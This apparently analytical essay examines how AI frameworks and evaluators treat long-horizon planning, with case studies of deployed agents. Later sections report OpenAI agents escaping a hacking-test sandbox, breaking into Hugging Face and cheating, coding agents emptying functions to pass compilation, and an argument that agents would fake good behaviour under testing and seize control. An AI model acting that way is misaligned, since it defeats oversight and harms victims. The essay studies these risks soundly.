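Shevlane and colleagues give one of two reasons for most entries in their table of dangerous capabilities. Offensive capabilities, such as hacking and manipulation, are useful for exerting influence or threatening security. Others, such as knowing when a test is under way, would help an AI system evade human oversight. Long-horizon planning could serve either purpose but is specific to neither, much like the "generically useful" abilities they leave out. Planning is also part of how they describe other entries. Political strategy includes the planning an actor needs to gain influence, and hacking includes making good decisions after breaking into a network. An evaluator who scored every entry separately would therefore count some planning ability more than once.

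The European code avoids this problem by separating the sources of a risk from the risk itself. It lists 14 kinds of capability that can be sources of risk, including "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", offensive hacking and weapons capabilities. The list also includes general abilities that Shevlane and colleagues would probably have left out, such as using tools, learning new tasks and processing images. The code specifies four risks that developers must consider: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Even its description of loss of control, which names deception, self-improvement and other possible causes, does not mention planning. A developer that follows the code must therefore consider planning as a possible source of risk, but does not have to manage it as a risk in itself.

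The European Commission's text puts "goal-pursuing" in a separate list of propensities, in the same entry as power-seeking and harmful resistance to changes of goal. But if Soares is right that long-term ability comes with persistence, planning and goal-pursuing will rise together. A developer that finds a large improvement in planning would then have a reason to test for goal-pursuing too, even if no incident has suggested a problem.

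OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "Long-range Autonomy" as a separate capability but gives it a lower status than weapons or hacking. It defines the term as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long-horizon sequence of actions that is enough to realize a serious threat, such as a cyberattack, including deceiving people where the attack requires it. This is narrower than Shevlane and colleagues' definition of planning because it counts only sequences that lead to a listed kind of harm, but broader in another respect because the model has to carry the sequence out.

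OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the resulting risk meets five criteria. The capability must have an identifiable causal path to severe harm, and evaluators must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet these criteria. OpenAI lists Long-range Autonomy as a "Research Category" instead, along with others such as replicating without human help, because it considers the threat scenarios not yet mature enough.

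OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category. For Long-range Autonomy, it promises further research, and it requires a report on safeguards against misalignment only if the model is already High or Critical in a tracked category. A model that plans exceptionally well but has no dangerous specialist skill would therefore trigger neither requirement.

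However, some of the ways a model could reach the Critical level in the tracked categories require planning and execution. In cybersecurity, one way is to devise and execute new strategies for attacking well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal. In biology, one way is to complete the whole process of making a dangerous agent without human intervention, using connected equipment. OpenAI also warns that a model with both strong hacking skills and Long-range Autonomy could get around the company's monitoring and so undermine its ability to manage every other risk. This comes close to treating planning as a risk multiplier, although the framework has no level for the combination.

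OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements, gives sustained work a more direct role. Its three tiers for loss of control depend partly on how well a model executes long projects:

- In tier 1, the model reliably completes complex tasks of several steps but falls short of expert humans.
- In tier 2, it has roughly the impact of an expert who carries out complex, sustained tasks.
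- In tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for extended periods.

Each tier also describes an ability to deceive. A tier 2 model can reliably evade detection by many kinds of evaluation, and a tier 3 model can hide so well that monitoring cannot rule out that it has escaped control. This makes the tiers hard to apply to a model that can execute long plans but not deceive, or the reverse. For example, a model that can run a company for a year but can't conceal anything fits tier 3 on execution and tier 1 on deception. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and still bases its own decisions on its *Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise that framework to better reflect what future models can do.

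In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its safety framework and added an approach to the risk that an autonomous system would deliberately undermine human control (Google DeepMind, 2025). The approach started by looking for a basic level of instrumental reasoning, which is reasoning about which intermediate steps would serve a goal. This ability is close to planning, but the concern is with its use to undermine human control.

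The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* merges misalignment and machine-learning research into one chapter. That chapter has one heading for a level of stealth and situational awareness and another for levels of research ability. Neither heading mentions instrumental reasoning or planning. Both companies' frameworks give AI research a firmer place in their structure than the general ability to complete long projects.

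### What should evaluators measure?

In its 2025 call for proposals for better tests of AI capabilities, Coefficient Giving, a funder then called Open Philanthropy, said it generally prefers tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of their general precursors. For example, it would rather fund a test of offensive hacking than one of programming, ideally one focused on the hardest steps of an attack. The reason is construct validity, since a programming score reflects many skills that are irrelevant to an attack and may miss the skill whose absence usually stops attackers. CSIS similarly recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can achieve with and without a model.

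In the same call, Coefficient Giving asks for something that looks much more like a test of planning, which would measure whether an AI system can quickly master unfamiliar environments where others oppose it. The funder is especially interested in systems that produce winning strategies in several domains, such as new games, cyber threats and acquiring real-world resources, without special preparation for any of them. This covers most of what Shevlane and colleagues require, including adversaries. The funder's general preference does not rule this test out because it comes with a threat scenario, in which an AI system escapes human control and has to outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it.

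Another approach is to measure performance on one demanding kind of project and treat it as a sign of performance on others. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that should require a developer to have strong protections. Five concern weapons, hacking and persuasion. The sixth is AI research and development. A model would reach this threshold if it could do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at a similar cost, or if it greatly accelerated progress by some other means. Planning and coordination appear only in a closing list of further possibilities. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

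Karnofsky includes AI research mainly because of the danger of a feedback loop. The top teams have at most a few hundred researchers each, and a model that could replace them might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands. But he argues that the test would be worthwhile even without this danger. Models will probably become good at AI research before other research, because developers have strong reasons to train them for it, experiments give results quickly, and little of the work needs a physical presence. The test could also show whether models working together can complete complex projects that need many steps, creativity and responses to unexpected problems. He thinks this would help to assess the wider risk of AI systems that automate large, ambitious projects for people with bad intentions or for themselves.

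There is a good argument for using AI research as an early warning. If models master it first, a low score is reassuring about long projects in other fields, and a high score gives people time to prepare. But the same features that would let models master it first make it a weaker measure of general planning. Quick experiments let a model succeed through repeated trial and error, whereas the shop owner has to sign her lease months before she learns whether the location was right. The model also has no opponent, so it could become an excellent AI researcher without showing that it can handle late feedback or a rival.

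AI models might also become able to run a campaign to influence local politicians before they can replace a research team, the reverse of the order Karnofsky expects. Such a campaign requires patience and an understanding of people, but much less technical knowledge. If models develop this ability first, a low score in AI research would be falsely reassuring. Evaluators could check which ability comes first by giving the same models long projects in both fields.

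The case for measuring planning itself is that tests of specific dangers can miss harms nobody has listed. Suppose a model gradually buys up the supply of an essential medicine through dozens of small companies, each making only ordinary purchases. It doesn't need to hack anything or know how to make a weapon, so it could score zero on tests of both. A test of long projects with many parts could at least show that the model can run such an operation. OpenAI's first criterion, an identifiable path to harm, excludes harms that no one has thought of. Karnofsky himself says that better planning, coordination and evasion of oversight could let AI systems work together on large operations, with risks that are hard to predict.

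An improvement in general planning ability is hard to act on as a warning because no particular safeguard follows from it. By contrast, if a model becomes much better at helping amateurs make a virus, its developer can train it to refuse such requests, and companies that sell DNA can screen their orders. Planning scores are also likely to rise with most new models, so a company that treated every rise as an alarm would soon start ignoring them.

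A general score can be useful even when nobody has decided which harm it stands for. The European Commission's code lets a developer treat a new model as about as safe as one that has already been fully assessed if, among other conditions, the new model does not score noticeably higher on tests of either general or risk-specific capabilities. The developer uses the general score only to check whether the earlier assessment still applies. A planning test would fit well into such a rule. Coefficient Giving suggests a related use, asking whether cheap tests could show when an expensive one is necessary.

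A broad planning test is most useful for deciding when to examine a system more closely. Evaluators can then use tests of specific dangers to decide which protections to add. The broad test can only show when closer examination is needed if its scores rise and fall with the abilities that evaluators care about.

### Is there one general ability?

Coefficient Giving lists the relationship between general planning ability and narrow dangerous capabilities as an open problem. It asks how reliably simple measures predict complex abilities, and whether researchers can break dangerous capabilities into components they can track separately.

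Factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists developed to study human intelligence, is one way to look for such components. The researcher gives many models the same set of tests and examines which scores rise and fall together. In the simplest version, a model's standardized score on test j is

xⱼ = λⱼg + eⱼ,

where g is the model's level of a general ability, λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on it, and eⱼ covers everything specific to the test. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λ values. Suppose a programming test has a λ of 0.9, a business simulation 0.8 and an unfamiliar game 0.7.

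| Pair of tests | Correlation if only g connects them |
|---|---|
| Programming and business | 0.72 |
| Programming and game | 0.63 |
| Business and game | 0.56 |

If the business simulation and the game in fact had a correlation of 0.85, they would share something beyond g. It might be planning, but could also be the ability to keep good notes or read long texts. The method finds abilities that vary together, and researchers have to decide what to call them.

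The call cites Burnell and colleagues (2023) as relevant work on components. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, they found that three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, described the scores of models at the time better than a single factor did. None of the three is planning. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because those models answered questions and continued texts but did not work through long tasks as agents.

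A strong general factor would still not prove that planning is one ability. Developers improve many things at once, so newer models tend to be better at everything. The four imaginary models below show how this can affect a correlation.

| Model | Year of release | Hacking score | Business score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2025 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2025 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2026 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 70 |

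Across all four models, the correlation between hacking and business performance is 0.92, yet within each year, the better hacker is worse at business. Researchers could use the high correlation to predict whether a future model will be good at both, as long as developers keep improving both. But it would be misleading as evidence of whether training a model to hack makes it better at planning in business. To test that, researchers would have to compare models of the same generation, or train one ability and measure the other.

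Results are mixed on whether models have a general planning ability that carries across tasks. Models ranked similarly on Everitt and colleagues' four tasks, which suggests a shared trait, but all four tasks involved blocks. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro on puzzles and OpenAI's agents in research were much more successful at some kinds of task than at others.

This unevenness doesn't rule out a general ability, since some tasks may be harder for every model. Evidence against a general ability would be different models leading on different tasks, such as one clearly ahead in long software projects and another clearly ahead in long negotiations. The business simulations and games can't settle this, because they have too few models in common and their results depend too much on the harness.

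A more convincing study would extend Everitt and colleagues' method to long tasks in several fields, and predict each model's scores from its performance on short tasks that need the same knowledge. If models that beat their predicted scores in business also beat them in software and laboratory planning, something general would be helping them carry out long tasks. If the gaps between predicted and actual scores were unrelated across fields, there would be much less support for the idea of a general planning ability.

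Dangerous abilities do not appear to advance together. CSIS puts hacking well ahead of biology and nuclear weapons because hackers work entirely on computers, developers train models heavily on code, and a program can easily check whether an attack succeeded. Biology still requires materials and laboratory technique, and nuclear weapons require fissile material and specialized facilities. CSIS is comparing what actors can achieve with a model, so the gap could be large even if the model planned equally well in all three fields. A planning score alone would therefore be a poor predictor of which danger comes first.

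### Hacking as a case where both abilities matter

To break into a large network, an attacker needs technical knowledge at each step, but must also keep track of what earlier steps have revealed and choose the next target. CSIS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. METR's general time horizon has also been doubling every few months.

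The similar pace might mean that one growing ability to complete long tasks drives both trends. But the two measures overlap, because METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks. Training on code could also raise both measures by making each step more reliable, without improving planning. A comparison with long tasks that require neither code nor hacking would be more informative.

An attack in July 2026 closely combined planning ability with hacking skill. According to CSIS, OpenAI models in an internal hacking test used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their isolated environment. They gained wider privileges, moved from system to system and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Each action required specialist knowledge, and the attack as a whole also required the models to use the results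 of one action to make the next possible. However, a list of the completed actions doesn't show which ability was harder to acquire.

Evaluators could measure planning and technical skill separately in a simulated network by helping the model with one at a time. They could give it a correct plan for the attack and leave the technical work to it. Or they could give it a tool that carries out any technical step it chooses, so it only has to decide what to do and in what order. The results for two imaginary models might look like this.

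| Help from the evaluators | Success of model A | Success of model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| A correct plan | 15% | 60% |
| A tool for the technical steps | 60% | 15% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |

Without help, the models look equally dangerous. Model A plans well but lacks technical skill, so a criminal who already has good hacking tools could make it far more dangerous. Model B has the skill but needs someone to direct it. They call for different precautions, but reporting only the first row would give them the same score. Even with a plan and a tool, both models fail a fifth of the time, which suggests that they make mistakes in following the plan or fail to recover from unexpected events.

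To measure how well a model sustains a whole attack, evaluators could also start it at each stage, with everything before that stage already done. Suppose there are six stages and the model succeeds at them 90%, 80%, 90%, 70%, 90% and 80% of the time. If nothing went wrong between stages, it would complete the whole attack about 33% of the time, the product of the six rates. If it completed only 10% of full attacks, the gap of 23 percentage points would come from having to sustain the work, for example because the model loses track of a password it found two stages earlier or leaves traces that alert the defenders. This estimate assumes that the prepared starting points are no easier than the situations the model would create for itself. Evaluators could check this by saving the state of the network during the model's own successful runs and starting the later stages from there.

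Comparing a model's results across fields would show whether an improvement carries over from one to another. If a new model completes many more full cyberattacks than its predecessor but does no better in a long business simulation, the gain is probably specific to hacking. If it improves in both while its scores on short technical tasks stay the same, it has more likely become better at long tasks in general. That would matter outside computer security, because the same improvement would help with any other goal, including harmful ones that no current test covers.

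## What deployed systems show

Controlled tests let evaluators repeat a task and change one thing at a time, but even the business tests use imaginary money. Companies have also let language models do real work for days or months. In these cases the model may not have done all the planning, since people may have chosen the goal, worked out the steps or stepped in when something went wrong. The table shows who filled each of these roles in five cases.

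| Case | Who set the goal | Who made the plan | What people did during the work | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop in Anthropic's offices, 2025 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | the model | delivered goods, stopped bad deals, improved the harness | Anthropic |
| Translation of the program Bun, May 2026 | an engineer | mostly the engineer | one engineer watched and redirected the agents | the same engineer |
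| Research tasks at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | researchers overall, agents in detail | intervened in over half of the successful tasks of 4–8 hours | OpenAI |
| Two unpublished research questions, 2026 | the researchers who had studied them | the model | fixed a software fault, extended the deadline, asked for clearer writing | outside researchers |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI set a hacking test, and its agents chose the target | the agents | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents a week later | OpenAI and METR |

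### A shop run by Claude

In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose what to sell, set prices and decided when to reorder. Staff from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, stocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler. Its only real trading partners were therefore its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

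The shop lost money. Its worst loss came when the agent bought a large number of metal cubes, which had become popular with the staff, and sold them for less than they cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for a cola after a customer pointed out that the staff refrigerator next to the shop had the same drink for free.

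The agent did not reliably learn from these mistakes. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up nearly all its customers. The agent agreed this was a problem and said it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 similarly broke its own rule in YC-Bench. Anthropic suspects that the agent's discounts continued because training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the agent's losses partly reflect that propensity and understate how well the model could have planned.

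On 31 March the agent invented a conversation with a woman named Sarah at Andon Labs, and became hostile when a real employee told it that she did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It stopped claiming to be human only after its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff, which also never happened, at which it supposedly learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or the recovery. A developer could not rely on this kind of recovery, in which a second false belief happened to cancel the first.

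In December a second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported that the business had improved. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 had taken over, and the shop had added a second machine in San Francisco and branches in New York and London. The agent could now look up what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic charts the profits but states no total. One message from the period lists revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, and understates the remaining gap by $63.55, at $12,287.25.

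The message came from a second agent, Seymour Cash, which Anthropic had added as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the agents gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suggests that the shop may have made money despite its chief executive. Each agent was a poor check on the other because both ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses.

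A fixed procedure helped more. The agent now had to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them, which made its prices higher and its promises more realistic. As with the fixed rules in CEO-Bench, the people who wrote the procedure deserve part of the credit.

People also rescued the business from bad deals. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price agreed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who had reported it as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Simulated businesses have few customers like these, who invent schemes for fun and change them when one stops working. Anthropic says the shop also benefited when these customers eventually lost interest. Since the models, tools, instructions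 and customers all changed, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better planning by the models.

### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and Bun had crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, rejects many memory mistakes before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner is describing his employer's product.

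Sumner made the main strategic decisions. He chose to translate everything at once and to make the new code mirror the old as closely as possible. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and had agents study how each part of the program used memory. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. About 50 automated workflows followed. In a typical workflow, one agent did a piece of work, two others looked for errors in it, and a fourth made the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at a time.

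For most of the eleven days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed the workflows when something went wrong. Two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began to undo each other's work, so he changed the workflow to forbid the commands responsible. Later he asked for code that compiles, meaning the computer accepts it as a valid program, and some agents responded by replacing faulty functions with empty ones. He gave the reviewing agents a new rule, and the problem stopped within hours.

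The port is therefore better evidence of execution than of planning. The agents also had unusually good feedback, because a mistake usually produced an error message or a failed test that showed the next agent where to look. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and that nothing worked afterward. The agents then dealt with about 16,000 compiler errors. Once they could run the complete test suite, they cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. This agrees with the execution tests, in which agents recover more easily when something alerts them to an error.

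Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours. That is hundreds of times longer than any time horizon METR has measured, but the figures aren't directly comparable because METR excludes work that people could divide among themselves. Spread over 1,448 files, 6,000 hours comes to about four hours per file, well within the range METR has measured. Some of the work was harder to divide. Sumner wanted the new program split into about 100 parts, but many of them turned out to have circular dependencies. Agents had to decide where the code causing these dependencies belonged before other agents could move it.

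Every test passed before Sumner adopted the new version, yet users found faults that the old one did not have. He lists 19 known ones, all since repaired. In one case, the new code contained a temporary value for a storage limit and a comment that a later phase would supply the right one. The temporary value stayed, so the number of long file names Bun could track fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. An agent cannot make this kind of mistake on a short task, because it has nothing to remember until a later phase.

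The port cost about $165,000 in computing fees at public prices. Outside evidence also suggests that the port works. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including several from Bun. However, nobody has checked the estimate that the port would have taken three engineers a year without AI, and no team has attempted it that way.

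### How much research the laboratories delegate

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked.

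People still decide the purpose of most of this work. OpenAI says its researchers set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. When the company sorted the agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share, although every type had grown since January. A plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out, so a small share could still matter a great deal. But the finding fits the definition, under which people hand over tasks they have already specified. Fortune (2026) contrasts the intern with the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028. That system could choose its own research questions and would need less supervision.

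Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI says success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on more complex tasks. The intervention rate is hard to interpret because a researcher answering a simple question counts the same as one replacing the whole plan. Some agents might also have succeeded if nobody had intervened. A language model judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

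Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes a different measure, an index published by Anthropic that rates the company's research and development from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. No area had reached level 5, which would require Claude to identify the problem as well as solve it.

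Even at level 4, a person supplies the goal, and Claude does much of the planning needed to reach it. If the ratings are right, the change since February is large. However, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records such as messages on the chat platform Slack. Anthropic also notes that its own models did the rating. Such records can easily omit help that a researcher gave in person or work that an agent had to do twice.

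Anthropic's earlier evidence, a survey of staff who used the models, was weaker still. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Work records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to estimate how much time a model saved. But neither company has compared similar projects with and without agents.

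Records of how long agents run describe ordinary use better than either index. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study by Anthropic, found that the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months among the longest sessions. These are minutes of the agent's time, so they can't be compared with METR's horizons. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the models could already work alone for longer than users let them. Deployment can therefore lag behind capability, and a short run may reflect the user's caution more than the model's limits.

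### Engineering without a research result

Agents are now very good at reproducing published research. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether they can get the same results as a paper when given its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Original research also requires working out which experiments would answer the question.

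Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was designed for. The agent had six days for each question, specialized processors for experiments, internet access and $3,000 for its own computing fees. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work.

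They rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, which included reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and writing complete papers. The only fault the agents could not fix was in the harness. The authors also noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own, so the agents understood the questions and had sensible ideas about where to begin.

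The agents' main problem was how they chose between ideas. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses first, on small or artificial datasets, and abandoned them when the results were poor. If a good idea passes such a test only 30% of the time, an agent that tests three good ideas once each would reject all three about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) and end up with a weaker one. The agents could have afforded larger tests, since each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. In the study of personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5.

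The agents also responded badly to criticism. They could have their drafts reviewed by other AI tools, which found many of the weaknesses that human experts later identified. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents reacted by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours.

Everitt and colleagues had seen something similar on a much smaller scale, with models measuring blocks less carefully when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. The results are harder to reconcile with ARC-AGI-3, where the best models explore unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. One difference is that a game shows the effect of each action immediately, and finishing a level proves that the player understood it. In research, a failed experiment may mean that the idea is wrong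 or that the experiment was too small. Opus 4.8 is also older than the models with the highest scores on the games.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But bias is unlikely to explain everything, because both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. The researchers disagree on whether the cause is a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

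Of the five cases, this one has the best documentation of planning. The agents made their own plans, and Kirgis and colleagues recorded every human intervention. Humans intervened three times and never told an agent what to investigate.

### Agents that would not stop

The research agents gave up on their best ideas within hours, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents pursued a goal far beyond what anyone had intended, when they left an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

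The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. No person planned it or kept it going. The agents shared their findings, and many worked towards the same goal although the test was set up to keep them apart. They treated the limits of the test as obstacles, as Soares predicted of systems that can finish long and surprising tasks. The two agents in Anthropic's shop coordinated far worse, but they ran on 2025 models and had a vaguer goal.

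Large numbers can make up for a lack of foresight, however. If each of 700 agents has only a 1% chance of finding a way past an obstacle, and their chances are independent, at least one will almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%). A shared message board then lets the others continue from there. The group can get far by trial and error even if no agent plans more than a few steps ahead. This would count for little under Shevlane and colleagues' definition of long-horizon planning, but the harm to the victim of an attack is the same either way.

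The incident is unusually credible evidence of capability in that OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate it. But it is a selected case. No one writes a report when an agent meets a barrier and stops, so we can't estimate from incidents alone how often agents persist. Anthropic's monitoring gives a rough sense of scale. According to Raj, the company had about 30,000 agents working on its most-used internal platform at any time in August. In a month, an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000. A blocked action may have been a harmless mistake, and a harmful plan can consist of many actions that each look harmless. The company's slower monitoring system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reached a person.

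### Selected successes and missing comparisons

Companies choose which of their successes to publish. Kirgis and colleagues point out that it costs little to have an AI system write a paper, so a developer can submit many and announce only the one that a conference accepts. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Reviewers are also inconsistent. When one conference had two committees judge the same papers, it found that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

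Published accounts of long projects also favour successes. Sumner did not expect the port to work and was prepared to lose a week on it. If it had failed, he might not have written about it. Large samples of ordinary use are less selective. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. But these were interactive sessions in which a person could steer the agent, so they show little about what an agent would do alone for a week.

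Companies could make such cases more informative by announcing a project's goal, budget and test of success before it starts. They could then record every intervention and whether it gave permission, supplied information, corrected an error or changed the plan. A second team could attempt the same work with an older model or without one.

As one such precaution, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors, who specialize in AI evaluation, for predictions in advance. The median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents' papers would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve.

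## Whether stronger planners can be tested

Evaluators usually assume that an AI system behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. A system that plans well might have a reason to act differently, since its developers use the test to decide whether to release it. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that tests are unlikely to reveal how dangerous such a system is, and that governments should forbid developers from building one.

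### The argument step by step

The article is about "long-term planning agents", a term its lead author, Michael Cohen, discussed in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American policy group. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and it prefers plan A to plan B when it expects A to serve a given goal better over a long time. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize its reward over a long period. The definition describes how a system chooses plans, so even a poor planner can meet it. The article's proposed ban covers only agents that are also capable enough to escape human control.

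The argument combines claims about capability with claims about propensity.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent chooses plans by how well they serve a goal over a long time | propensity, by design |
| 2. People could stop the agent or withhold its reward, so taking control away from them would serve the goal | incentive |
| 3. The agent would take control if it expected to succeed | propensity |
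| 4. It can find and carry out a plan that succeeds | capability |
| 5. It can tell a staged opportunity to escape from a real one | capability |
| 6. It behaves well when it recognises a test, because its developers will release it only if it passes | propensity |
| 7. Nobody knows how to build such an agent so that it would decline a real opportunity | state of knowledge |

If the first six steps hold, a tester can't safely find out whether the agent would try to escape. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, points out that a real opportunity to escape is dangerous because the agent may take it. A staged opportunity is safe but uninformative, because the agent recognises it as a test and declines. Under step 7, developers also can't rely on a design they know to be safe in place of the missing test.

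The long time span matters most in steps 2 and 3. For example, an agent might earn one point a day but face a 1% chance each day that people switch it off for good. If it obeys, it can expect 99 × (1 − 0.99ᴴ) points over H days. It could instead try to take control at the start, which earns it a point every day if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

| Horizon in days | Expected points if it obeys | If it tries, with a 5% chance of success | If it tries, with a 50% chance of success |
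|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 63 | 5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 50 | 500 |

With a 50% chance of success, trying becomes the better choice at a horizon of about 160 days, but with a 5% chance the horizon has to be nearly 2,000 days. For an agent that cares only about points, a longer horizon and greater ability therefore both make the attempt more attractive.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that real systems pursue only points. In the interview, Cohen accepts that people mostly don't. Many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and he doesn't know what in human development explains this. He also says that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to make them. In 2024 he described chatbots as a hybrid whose strength came from imitating human text, with only weak reinforcement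 learning on top. He expects systems that only imitate people to be much safer. Developers have since used reinforcement learning more heavily, so his description of chatbots is less reassuring now.

*The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026), a talk abstract, lists three possible solutions: pessimism, human imitation and myopia. A pessimistic agent judges an action by the worst of several plausible outcomes instead of the average. A myopic agent cares only about a short period. In one design that Cohen described in the interview, a person talks to the agent in a sealed room, and the period the agent cares about ends before the door opens. In the example above, an agent with a ten-day horizon obeys even if it has a 50% chance of taking control. But Cohen warns that all these solutions seem to make a system less capable. Developers who adopt them could lose to competitors who don't, so he expects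 that countries will need an agreement.

### Do models recognise tests, and does it matter?

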